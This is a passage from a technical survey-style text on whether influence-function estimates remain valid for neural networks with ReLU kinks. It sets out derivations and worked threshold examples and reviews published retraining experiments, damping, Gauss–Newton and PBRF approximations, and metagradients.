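| Memorised historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

After the K-FAC edit, the model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with a supplied source. Recall of facts without a source fell to 74–86%, and arithmetic to 66–74%. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The flat directions evidently support arithmetic and factual recall as well as storing quotations.

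It is less clear how much of this depends on curvature, since SVD did about as well on the 7B model. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on historical quotations in the 1B model, which recited 27.7% of them exactly after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit. K-FAC also did better on a vision transformer trained with 10% random labels. Both edits cut the share of memorised labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, but K-FAC raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, while SVD raised it to 67.8%.

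None of these models tests the effect of kinks, because their activations are smooth (SwiGLU in OLMo-2 and GELU in the vision transformer). But the choice of matrix matters more here than the choice of activation. Merullo and colleagues collect gradients using labels drawn from the model's own predictions. This makes the average residual zero at every input, which removes the boundary curvature even in a ReLU network. So kinks are no reason to distrust the same decomposition on a ReLU model. A more likely source of error would be K-FAC's approximation, which treats a layer's inputs and its incoming gradients as statistically independent.

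## Does the influence-function formula hold when the loss has kinks?

The influence-function formula gives the exact response to an infinitesimal change in one example's weight when the minimum is inside a cell. Most users want the effect of removing a whole example, which is a large enough change to push the parameters across kinks, however much data there is. If the minimum is on a kink, the formula can be wrong even for an infinitesimal change.

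### Where the formula comes from

Let L(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, with a minimum at θ*, and let ℓ(θ) be the loss on one example. Giving that example extra weight ε changes the objective to L + εℓ, which has its minimum at θ(ε).

1. The gradient is zero at the new minimum, so ∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(θ(ε)) = 0.
2. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(θ*) = 0, where H is the Hessian of L at θ*.
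3. Solving for the response gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*).

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the estimated change in the parameters is H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*)/n. The dot product of this change with the gradient of another quantity, such as the loss on a test example, estimates the change in that quantity. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this classical tool from robust statistics to modern machine learning. The paper's derivation assumes that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex.

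The argument doesn't need strict convexity. Step 2 assumes that θ(ε) exists and is differentiable, and the implicit function theorem guarantees this if the gradient is zero at θ*, the gradient is continuously differentiable near θ*, and the Hessian at θ* is invertible. If the Hessian is also positive definite, θ(ε) is a local minimum for small ε. A non-convex loss can meet the theorem's three local conditions, but a ReLU network's loss can violate any of them.

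The worked examples in the rest of this section are original calculations, not published results.

### A minimum inside a cell

The loss is smooth inside a cell, so the theorem applies unchanged at a minimum there if the Hessian is invertible. The formula with the regular Hessian is then exact, but only when the weight on the training example is small enough that no unit switches on or off.

Removing one of n examples changes the gradient by order 1/n, so the parameters also move by order 1/n. Each unit has one pre-activation per example, and the pre-activations near zero are about 1/n apart. The parameter change therefore crosses a few kinks per unit on average, and this number does not fall as the dataset grows. Each crossing changes the gradient by the same order as removing the example.

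In the earlier example with one threshold, the regular Hessian predicts half the true response. The model is f(x) = ReLU(x − θ), x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the target is 0.25. The minimum is at θ = 0.5, where the regular Hessian is 0.25 and the population Hessian is 0.125. Suppose we upweight the point x = 1 with target 0. The output there is 0.5, so the gradient of its loss is −0.5. The regular Hessian predicts that θ increases by 0.5/0.25 = 2 per unit of added weight, and the population Hessian predicts 4. With unlimited data, the exact minimum is at θ = 0.5 + 4ε for any added weight ε below 1/8, as the population Hessian predicts.

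Suppose we train on a large finite dataset, then add one copy of the same point and retrain, both times using gradient descent with tiny steps from θ = 0. The new point lowers the slope of the loss by 0.5/n. Between kinks the slope rises by 0.25 per unit of θ, so θ must move a further 2/n to offset this drop. But each kink on the way lowers the slope by another 0.25/n, which adds 1/n to the distance. Kinks are 2/n apart on average, so the mean distance m between the two trained values of θ satisfies m = 2/n + m/2, which gives m = 4/n.

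| Kinks crossed | Distance moved | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/n | 37% |
| 1 | 3/n | 22% |
| 2 | 4/n | 14% |
| 3 or more | 5/n or more | 27% |

The regular Hessian is therefore exactly right in about a third of datasets and too low in the rest. The population Hessian gets the average right but is far off in individual cases, with a standard deviation of 2.8/n. It can be more reliable for groups than for single points, provided the group is a small share of the data. Adding 100 copies to a much larger dataset moves the threshold by 400/n on average, with a standard deviation of only 28/n.

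Differentiating through the whole of training does not recover the missing part. This method, called unrolled differentiation, does not assume that training ended at a minimum. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write it as a recursion that runs alongside SGD. If r is the current response of the parameters to the extra weight, each step with learning rate η replaces it with

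(I − η · batch Hessian) r − η · (the upweighted example's contribution to the batch gradient)

On a ReLU network, the batch Hessian is the regular Hessian. In the threshold example with fresh random data at each step, it averages 0.25 near the minimum, so r averages 0.5/0.25 = 2. Yet SGD's average position moves by about 4 per unit of weight when η is small.

Both numbers are correct derivatives. For a fixed sequence of batches, the final threshold jumps at some values of ε, because a slight change in weight can move a training step to the other side of a kink. Between jumps, the slope is 2. Averaging over runs turns the jumps into extra slope, just as averaging over data turns jumps in the gradient into boundary curvature. Estimating the effect of removal on a typical training run requires the slope of this average, which includes the contribution from the jumps.

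### A minimum on a kink

Where a kink bends the loss upward strongly enough, the minimum can sit exactly on it. Consider the loss

½(ReLU(−θ) + 1)² + ½(θ + 0.5)²

The loss is the sum of the losses on two examples, one with output ReLU(−θ) and target −1, and the other with output θ and target −0.5. Its slope is −0.5 just below θ = 0 and +0.5 just above it, so the minimum is at 0. If reweighting adds a gradient g, the two slopes become g − 0.5 and g + 0.5. As long as |g| < 0.5, they have opposite signs and the minimum stays at 0. When g exceeds 0.5, the minimum moves to (0.5 − g)/2.

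Software that sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0 reports a gradient of 0.5 and a Hessian of 1 at this minimum. The influence formula then predicts that the minimum moves by −g, but it doesn't move. The formula can also predict no movement when the minimum does move. The first example has a reported gradient of 0, so its estimated influence is zero, but that example alone creates the kink, and removing it moves the minimum to −0.5.

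With several parameters, the minimum can still slide along the surface on which the unit's pre-activation is zero. Let the columns of a matrix U be perpendicular unit vectors along that surface. The correct response is

dθ/dε = −U (UᵀHU)⁻¹ Uᵀ∇ℓ

This formula inverts the Hessian only along the surface and allows no movement across it. For example, on the loss |u| + ½v², a small added gradient of (0.3, 0.3) moves v by −0.3 and leaves u at zero. The formula requires UᵀHU to be invertible and the loss to rise at a positive rate on both sides of the surface. For a first-layer unit, the surface is flat, and H can be the regular Hessian from either side. In deeper layers, the surface generally curves, so H needs an extra term for its curvature.

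A version of this correction has long been used for the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty has a kink wherever a coefficient is zero, and many fitted coefficients are exactly zero. *Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) derives an estimate of the Lasso's prediction for an example left out of the fit. The formula inverts a matrix built only from the features whose correlation with the residuals has reached the penalty's limit, which are normally the features with non-zero coefficients. In a simulation with 5,000 examples and 4,000 features, the estimated prediction error was close to the true one, while the usual five-fold cross-validation gave biased estimates.

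The Lasso is easier to handle than a ReLU network because its kinks come from the penalty, so removing an example doesn't change their location or size. In a ReLU network, a kink usually comes from one unit on one example, so its jump in slope is of order 1/n, comparable to the effect of removing another example.

In the threshold example with the target 2x − 1, the minimum falls on a kink in about a third of datasets, and the slope of the loss jumps there by 1/(3n). The examples above the threshold have gradients spread evenly between −1/3 and 1/3, so removing one changes the slope by up to 1/(3n) in either direction. For half of these examples, not counting the one that creates the kink, the jump absorbs the change and the minimum stays exactly where it was, while removing any one of the others moves it. Neither the ordinary formula nor the corrected one predicts both outcomes.

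### A flat minimum

When the loss has a flat direction, the Hessian H has no inverse, so practitioners usually add a damping term, replacing H with H + λI for some small positive λ. The damped formula gives the exact response, to first order, of a different objective, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² for leaving the current parameters θ*. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, damping divides the gradient by h + λ instead of h. With λ = 0.01, the response shrinks by about 1% in a direction with curvature 1 and by half in a direction with curvature 0.01. In a flat direction, the response is 100 times the gradient instead of infinite.

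The damped estimate can also have the wrong sign if the Hessian has negative eigenvalues and the damping is too small. At h = −0.02 and λ = 0.01, the divisor h + λ is −0.01, so the estimate moves the parameters uphill. The damping has to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 on a convolutional tanh network whose Hessian was not positive definite, so they needed damping even though the network had no kinks.

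The answer also depends on how the weights are scaled. The earlier one-unit network v · ReLU(wx) fits its target of 1 at x = 1 exactly. If we add a conflicting example with target 0 and weight ε, the best output becomes 1/(1 + ε), which for small ε is a fall of 1 per unit of weight. The damped formula predicts a fall of s/(s + λ), where s = v² + w² is the sharpness. With λ = 1, the predicted fall is 0.67 for the copy with v = w = 1 and 0.99 for the rescaled copy with v = 0.1 and w = 10. With λ = 0.01, both predictions are within 1% of the true value.

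The alternative to damping is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the Hessian on the directions with non-zero curvature and ignores the rest. In the last example, it gives exactly 1 for both copies. The flat direction in that example comes from rescaling, which leaves every example's loss unchanged, so no example's gradient has a component along it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general result of this kind without assuming convexity. If SGD converges to a set of local minima with suitably shrinking steps, the response from unrolled differentiation converges to the pseudo-inverse formula, plus a component in the flat directions that may depend on the history of training. If SGD converges to a saddle instead, they expect the response to diverge. They require the following:

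- The example's gradient has no component in the Hessian's flat directions. Otherwise the response diverges.
- The non-zero eigenvalues at the minima stay above some fixed positive number.
- Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges fast enough near the minima.
- The Hessian is bounded and Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes at a bounded rate.

The last condition excludes ReLU networks, so the theorem still requires smoothness, though it no longer requires convexity. On a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a correlation of about 90% between the two methods late in training, and the part the pseudo-inverse ignores had little effect on the predictions. On a ReLU network, though, comparing the two methods could not reveal an error caused by kinks, because both use the regular Hessian.

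In the extreme case where a network fits every example exactly, each training example has a zero gradient under squared error, so its estimated influence is zero. This is correct in the sense that the old parameters still minimise the loss after an example is removed. But retraining from scratch may lead to a different minimum. This discrepancy arises because the loss has many minima, and it would occur with a smooth network too.

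### Taking the limit of smooth models

The most common fix is to replace the kinked function with a smooth one, compute the influence, and take the limit as the smoothing goes to zero. This approach is well justified for kinked penalties. *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (Öllerer et al., 2015) replaces |β| with β · tanh(Kβ) and proves that the influence function converges to the Lasso's as K grows. For a different robust estimator, *High-dimensional outlier detection and variable selection via adaptive weighted mean regression* (2023) proves that the limit is the same for every choice of smooth penalty. *Asymptotic linear expansion of regularized M-estimators* (2019) uses the same approach to justify smooth penalties in large samples.

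The method also works for the convex kink above. If we replace ReLU with softplus of width τ, the Hessian at the minimum is about 1/(4τ) + 1.25. With τ = 0.01, the response to an added gradient g is about −0.04g, and it approaches the correct value, zero, as τ goes to zero.

Kinks that depend on the data are harder, because the answer can depend on the order of the limits. In the threshold example with the constant target, if we fix the dataset and shrink τ, eventually no example lies under softplus's bump of curvature, so the response goes to 2 at a minimum inside a cell. If we let the dataset grow first and then shrink τ, the response goes to 4. As before, the bump has to cover many examples to include boundary curvature.

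Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, extend the limit to networks with ReLU units. Their subject is training that resists outliers. A β-divergence is a measure of the difference between two distributions, and minimising it gives less weight to responses that the model considers improbable, with β = 0 recovering maximum likelihood. They define the influence function of a non-smooth network as the limit of those of smooth networks "whenever these limits exist". Theorem 4.2 in their paper states that the smooth formula carries over, with any element of the Clarke subdifferential in place of the gradient. For β = 0 and normally distributed errors, the influence of a response t at input x_i is

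(t − f(x_i)) · [Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ]⁺ ∇f(x_i)

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse and the sum runs over the training inputs. A component in the flat directions may come on top.

This formula contains no second derivative of the network. The theorem assumes a correctly specified model, in which the network outputs the true mean response at every training input. The average residual at each input is then zero, so the residual term of the Hessian and the boundary curvature both vanish. The theorem therefore covers only the case where kinks do no harm. It does not apply to the threshold example, where the network cannot match the target and the residual at the kink is −0.25.

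Ghosh and Jana also require smooth networks that converge uniformly to the ReLU network, and they show that the fitted parameters then converge too if the parameter space is compact (closed and bounded). But functions can converge without their derivatives converging, and the paper's appendix has no separate proof of Theorem 4.2. If no training input lies on a kink, softplus's gradients do converge to ReLU's, which supports the formula when the matrix in brackets is invertible. If an input does lie on a kink, different elements of the subdifferential can give different influences, so "any element" cannot be right in general.

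If a unit is off for every training input, its softplus version still has a tiny non-zero gradient. The inverse in the influence formula magnifies this gradient, so the estimated influence on the unit's bias can grow without limit as τ shrinks. With ReLU itself, the gradient is zero and the pseudo-inverse gives zero influence. Ghosh and Jana exclude such units, at least when they are off for all possible inputs, by assuming that only the usual symmetries of a network leave its function unchanged. Trained ReLU networks do not always satisfy that assumption.

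Averaging over parameters is another way to smooth. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also consider a model in which training draws parameters at random, with probability density proportional to exp(−βL), where β is an inverse temperature, unrelated to the β in β-divergence. Differentiating an average under this density gives a response of −β times the covariance between the quantity of interest and the example's loss. This expression contains no derivative of the loss, so kinks do not invalidate it. In the threshold example it gives about 4 if the distribution spans many kinks but stays close to the minimum. Their theorem concerns the opposite limit, in which the distribution shrinks onto the minima and the inverse Hessian reappears in the formula, and it requires three bounded derivatives.

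### Implicit differentiation without smoothness

Another option is a version of the implicit function theorem that allows kinks. Bolte, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization*, prove one using the conservative fields that justify backpropagation. Suppose that F(ε, θ) = 0 defines θ as a function of ε. F may have kinks, but it must be locally Lipschitz, which means that near any point, its value changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in its arguments. It must also have a conservative Jacobian, the counterpart of a conservative field for functions with several outputs. Each matrix in that Jacobian has a part A for ε and a part B for θ. If every B is invertible, the matrices −B⁻¹A form a conservative Jacobian for θ(ε).

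For an influence function, F is the gradient ∇L + ε∇ℓ. The theorem requires F to be locally Lipschitz, which allows kinks but not jumps, and a ReLU network's gradient has jumps. Katende's proposed condition for stable training has the same limitation, because it bounds the generalised Jacobian of one gradient step, which is possible only in regions where the step does not cross a kink.

Squared ReLU qualifies because its gradient has no jumps. An influence function for a network with squared ReLU units therefore has a rigorous basis if the rest of the network and the loss function are smooth and every generalised Hessian at the minimum is invertible. The clamps in some SwiGLU models do not qualify.

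Bolte and colleagues treat the Lasso, whose gradient also jumps, by rewriting the condition for a minimum. The same approach works on the convex kink above. Let P(v) be the value of θ that minimises ½(ReLU(−θ) + 1)² + ½(θ − v)². P is continuous and equals 0 for v between −1 and 0. The minimum of the full loss with an added gradient g satisfies θ = P(−0.5 − g), so it stays at 0 while g is between −0.5 and 0.5. P has slope zero at −0.5, so differentiating it gives the correct response of zero.

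The rewriting works because that kink bends upward and sits in a convex term. A general ReLU loss also has kinks that bend downward, where the minimisation that defines P can have two solutions far apart, and P jumps. In the threshold example with the constant target, the minimum in one cell can disappear as the weight changes. The threshold then moves to another cell, and no derivative at the starting point can describe that move.

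Bolte and colleagues also show how differentiating anyway can fail. In one experiment, the solution to the inner problem is a corner of a rectangle, and it jumps to a different corner when the outer parameters cross a line. Gradient descent with the usual software ends up circling through points that are not critical. In another, the inner problem minimises the fourth power of a distance, so its Hessian is zero at the solution. The solution is a smooth function of the outer parameters, but gradient ascent follows a chaotic path because the software has to invert a singular matrix. An influence estimate on a ReLU network can suffer from both jumps in the solution and flatness around it.

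### Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix

The Gauss–Newton matrix is a popular substitute for the Hessian because any positive damping makes it invertible. If the network fits its data exactly, the two matrices are equal.

Otherwise, the Gauss–Newton matrix does not restore the missing curvature. In the threshold example, it equals the regular Hessian, so the estimated response is again 2, half the average response from retraining.

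The estimate of 2 is, however, correct for a different objective. Suppose we replace every training target with the network's current prediction and then add the new example with weight ε. Minimizing this objective balances fitting the new example against keeping the other predictions unchanged. The replaced targets remove the boundary curvature, so with unlimited data the minimum moves by 2 per unit of weight.

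Kinks also matter much less for single examples in this version. After a move of order 1/n, the residual at a newly crossed kink is only of order 1/n, so crossing it changes the average slope by order 1/n². In a large dataset, this is far smaller than the slope of order 1/n that the added example contributes. The argument also doesn't require training to have finished, because the current parameters always minimise the distance to their own predictions.

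A Gauss–Newton influence estimate on a ReLU network is a defensible measure of how the network would adjust to an example while preserving its other predictions. It approximates retraining on the original targets only when the residual term and the boundary curvature are small and retraining would end near the same minimum.

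## How well do influence estimates work on trained ReLU networks, and are kinks to blame when they fail?

Influence estimates agree well with retraining on some small ReLU networks and poorly on most large ones. A test on a linear classifier shows that kinks alone can ruin an estimate. In neural networks, however, researchers have traced much of the disagreement to other causes, and similar failures occur with smooth activations.

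### How researchers score an influence estimate

Researchers usually test influence estimates on one test example and a few dozen training examples. They estimate how removing each training example would change the loss on the test example, then remove the training examples one at a time, retrain after each removal, and record the actual changes. Cold-start retraining begins from the original random weights, while warm-start retraining begins from the trained weights and takes much less compute.

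Pearson correlation measures how closely the estimated and actual changes follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their order. Both equal 1 when the agreement is perfect. Multiplying every estimate by the same positive number changes neither.

Correlations can therefore miss an error caused by kinks. In the earlier threshold example with a constant target, the estimate from the regular Hessian is half the average response to retraining for every added example, so the correlation between the two would still be exactly 1.

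### A kinked loss in a convex model

Koh and Liang first checked the formula on logistic regression, which has a smooth and convex loss. They trained a model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 most influential training examples.

They then trained a linear support vector machine to tell ones from sevens. It minimises

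0.005‖w‖² + average of max(0, 1 − s)

where s is the model's output multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. The second term is the hinge loss, which has a kink at s = 1. Koh and Liang set its derivatives at the kink to zero and compared the influence estimates with retraining for the 100 most influential training examples. The estimates were considerably too large.

This happens because the hinge loss is straight on both sides of its kink, so only the penalty on w contributes curvature, and the computed Hessian is 0.01 in every direction. The formula therefore multiplies every gradient by 100 and ignores how the other training examples limit the change. An example's loss starts to rise as soon as its score falls below 1, which opposes any further drop, and many examples can have scores close to 1.

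Koh and Liang fixed the estimate without retraining the model by replacing the hinge loss in the influence calculation with t · log(1 + e^((1−s)/t)), a smooth function that approaches the hinge loss as t shrinks. With t = 0.001, an example at the kink has a curvature of 1/(4t) = 250 instead of zero. The new estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the changes from retraining on the original hinge loss. The correlation was still 0.91 at t = 0.1, but it fell when t was too large.

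This is the most direct evidence that kinks can make influence estimates fail. Only the treatment of the kink changed, while the trained weights and the loss used for retraining stayed the same. The objective also has a single minimum, which rules out non-convexity as the cause.

Smoothing may not work as well on a ReLU network as it does on the hinge loss. Smoothing the hinge loss can only add positive curvature, because the loss always bends upward. A hidden unit's kink can bend the loss either way, so smoothing it can also add negative curvature and make the Hessian harder to invert.

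Koh and Liang suggest smoothing other non-differentiable components in the same way, and note that the hinge resembles a ReLU. But their neural network test did not check this suggestion, because it used a tanh network, which is already smooth. The network had 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of MNIST. Although training had not converged, the influence estimates for the 100 most influential examples had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the results of warm-start retraining.

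Koh and Liang applied influence functions to Inception v3, an image classifier with ReLU units, but retrained only its last layer. With the hidden layers frozen, the trainable part is a logistic regression, whose loss has no kinks. They used influence estimates to make imperceptible changes to single training images, and could flip the prediction on 335 of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Training only the last layer is therefore one way to avoid kinks on a ReLU network, but the resulting estimates ignore how an example shaped the hidden layers.

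### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the formula on a wider range of networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, because they could use a network small enough to compute its exact Hessian. It had one hidden layer of five ReLU units. When they trained it with weight decay, the influence estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the results of warm-start retraining. Without weight decay, the correlation fell to 0.508, and the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping.

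A network with kinks can therefore give excellent influence estimates. Kinks also don't easily explain why weight decay improved the estimates, since weight decay tends to leave larger residuals, which alone would increase the boundary curvature. Flat directions are a simpler explanation, because weight decay adds curvature to all of them. But this added curvature would also make any missing boundary curvature relatively less important, so the experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from kinks.

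Basu and colleagues found that making the network deeper lowered the correlation and raised the largest Hessian eigenvalue, with both ReLU and tanh units. Weight decay brought the predicted parameter changes closer to the actual ones with either activation. Since tanh has no kinks, depth and a lack of weight decay can harm influence estimates even without them. However, the trends don't come from matched ReLU and tanh networks, so kinks could still make the ReLU estimates somewhat worse.

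Increasing the width from 8 to 50 units also lowered the Spearman correlation, from 0.82 to 0.56. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with a less computationally demanding stochastic approximation made very little difference on Iris.

The larger image classifiers gave less consistent results. The table shows Pearson correlations for the test image with the highest loss and its 40 most influential training images.

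| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.41 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

VGG13 and the ResNets are standard ReLU designs, but their scores vary widely with the dataset and the test image. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, the correlation was 0.64 for the image with the highest loss and 0.25 for an image with a median loss. The presence of kinks alone cannot explain differences this large within one architecture. The size of the residuals at the kinks could vary between these cases, but Basu and colleagues did not measure it.

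On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, both correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15 on two test images. But the reference values were doubtful. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Retraining for two epochs without one image would include that change, which could easily hide the effect of removing the image.

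### Problems with the test itself

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) blame the validation procedure for at least part of the apparent failure. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing.

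This does not refute the earlier finding for networks in which every layer is trained, because Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer's parameters and retrained only that layer. As in the Inception experiment, this leaves a logistic regression on fixed features. Its loss is convex and has no kinks, whatever activation the hidden layers use, so depth can affect the result only by changing the features.

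Influence functions did worse in their experiments on larger datasets, which used a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Only the fully connected network on MNIST gave a significant correlation.

Their criticism of scoring the estimates by rank correlation is more convincing. They show two experiments with almost the same Spearman correlation, about 0.85, even though the estimates follow the actual changes closely apart from scale in one and deviate substantially in the other.

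They also question warm-start retraining. After they removed an example, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST. They interpret the jump as the network leaving its original minimum. The influence formula describes how a single minimum shifts, so it cannot predict a move to a different one.

Kinks could cause such jumps, because a minimum inside one cell can disappear when the weight on an example changes. But a smooth non-convex loss also has many minima, and an optimiser with a large step size can leave one of them, so the jumps alone don't show that kinks are the cause.

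Epifano and colleagues add that removing one example changes the objective by only 1/150 on Iris and 1/60,000 on MNIST. On a smooth loss, a smaller change makes the influence formula more accurate but the real effect harder to separate from training noise. On a ReLU network, the formula for a single example may not become more accurate as the dataset grows, because the resulting parameter change still crosses about as many kinks.

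### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between retraining and influence estimates into five parts. They start with cold-start retraining and change one thing at a time until they reach the usual estimate:

1. The warm-start gap comes from starting at the trained parameters θₛ instead of the original random weights.
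2. The proximity gap comes from adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖², which has the same effect as damping the Hessian.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with one that θₛ already minimises.
4. The linearisation error comes from treating the network as linear in its parameters and the loss as quadratic in the outputs.
5. The solver error comes from inverting the resulting matrix only approximately.

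The third change is useful because training often stops before it reaches a minimum. Warm-start retraining then moves the parameters even when no example is removed, and this movement can be much larger than the effect of removing one.

Bae and colleagues call the solution after the first three changes the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To remove an example with loss ℓ, set ε = 1/n and minimise

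average of D(f(θ), f(θₛ)) − εℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output is above the tangent line drawn at the old output. For half the squared error, D is ½(f(θ) − f(θₛ))², which doesn't depend on the original target. The PBRF balances raising the loss on the removed example, preserving the predictions on the training set, and staying near the trained parameters. Without damping, this is the objective from the previous section that the Gauss–Newton matrix solves to first order.

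The linearised version shows the connection. If G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, setting the gradient of the linearised objective to zero gives

(G + λI)(θ − θₛ) = ε∇ℓ(θₛ)

The solution is the standard damped influence estimate with the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian.

Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, and measured each part by the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training set. The fully connected networks below have two hidden layers.

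| Network and dataset | Activation | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Concrete | ReLU | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | ReLU | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | ReLU | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | ReLU | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
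| Autoencoder, MNIST | sigmoid | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |

The numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the networks have different outputs. In every row, the warm-start and non-convergence gaps are far larger than the linearisation and solver errors. The sigmoid autoencoder has the same pattern as the ReLU networks. A small transformer language model had a larger linearisation error, 5.0, but its warm-start and non-convergence gaps were about 58 and 62.

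For five networks trained on MNIST, the Pearson correlation between the influence estimates and the results of warm-start retraining ranged from −0.28 to 0.51. The estimates' correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates approximate the PBRF fairly accurately, but that the PBRF differs from the effect of retraining.

### Where kinks would appear in the five parts

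Kinks are not one of the five parts. They might seem to belong under linearisation error, since that step replaces the ReLU network with a linear one. If they did, the near-zero linearisation error would suggest that kinks are harmless.

However, the PBRF has already removed most of the harm by that stage, because it uses the network's own predictions as targets, which removes the boundary curvature (see the previous section). Errors caused by that curvature would appear one step earlier, in the non-convergence gap.

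In the threshold example with the constant target, retraining with an added training point shifts the threshold by 4/n on average. The undamped PBRF and the influence formula both give a shift of 2/n, so the linearisation error is zero. The whole 2/n discrepancy therefore counts as a non-convergence gap, even though training had converged completely.

The measured non-convergence gaps therefore include the effects of unfinished training and of two kinds of missing curvature, the boundary curvature and the residual term of the Hessian. Bae and colleagues found that the gap shrank with more epochs of training. This fits their explanation but does not separate the causes, because longer training usually also shrinks the residuals, which reduces the missing curvature.

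An additional experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating them. Bae and colleagues continued training from θₛ twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example. Subtracting one result from the other largely cancels the effect of longer training. The experiment keeps the original targets, so the kinks can still have their full effect. The table gives Pearson correlations with Hessian-based influence estimates for fully connected ReLU networks.

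| Dataset | Warm-start retraining | Difference between two runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Cancelling the extra training closes 46% to 94% of the gap between the first and last columns. Kinks are as present in the second column as in the first, so they cannot explain this improvement. They could explain some of the remaining gap, as could damping, the residual term and random differences between training runs. On Energy, little of the gap remains. As before, a correlation could miss an error in the scale of the estimates.

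Some uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabeled examples, do not require predicting the effect of retraining. In a test on a ReLU network, Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a subset of MNIST, then ranked all the images by each image's estimated influence on its own loss. Checking the top 20% by PBRF scores found over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence estimates also helped find them.

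Work on language models uses the same interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses a damped Gauss–Newton matrix to approximate the PBRF, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) relies on the same connection. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor results. These studies offer little evidence about kinks, since most language models have smooth activations and the PBRF largely avoids boundary curvature.

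### Following the whole of training

Another approach is to differentiate through every training step, as in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The result, which the paper calls a metagradient, is the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training, such as the weight on an example or the brightness of a pixel. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training.

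On standard training setups, these exact derivatives were often infinite and generally unhelpful. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this is because a trained model can respond so erratically to changes in its training setup that the slope at one point is a poor guide to the response at nearby points.

They measure this with a quantity called metasmoothness, which requires three training runs. The first uses the original data, the second shifts the data by a small amount h in some direction, and the third shifts it by 2h. Let a be the change in a parameter between the first two runs and b its change between the last two. Metasmoothness is

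weighted average of sign(a) · sign(b)

where each parameter's weight is proportional to |a + b|, its total change. The result is 1 if every parameter keeps moving in the same direction, and lower if many of them reverse.

Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-9 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and perturbed the pixels of 1,000 training images. Wider networks, batch normalisation before rather than after the activations, and smaller final outputs all increased metasmoothness, with a small loss of accuracy. Metagradients were also more useful in the smoother setups. In another experiment, they used metagradients to corrupt a small fraction of the training data, which cut a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best previous attack had cut it only to 91%.

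None of those three changes replaces the activation function, so the response to the data can become much smoother with the same activation. This suggests that kinks are not the only source of roughness and may not be the main one. But the changes could also affect how often units switch on and off during training, so the experiment does not rule kinks out.

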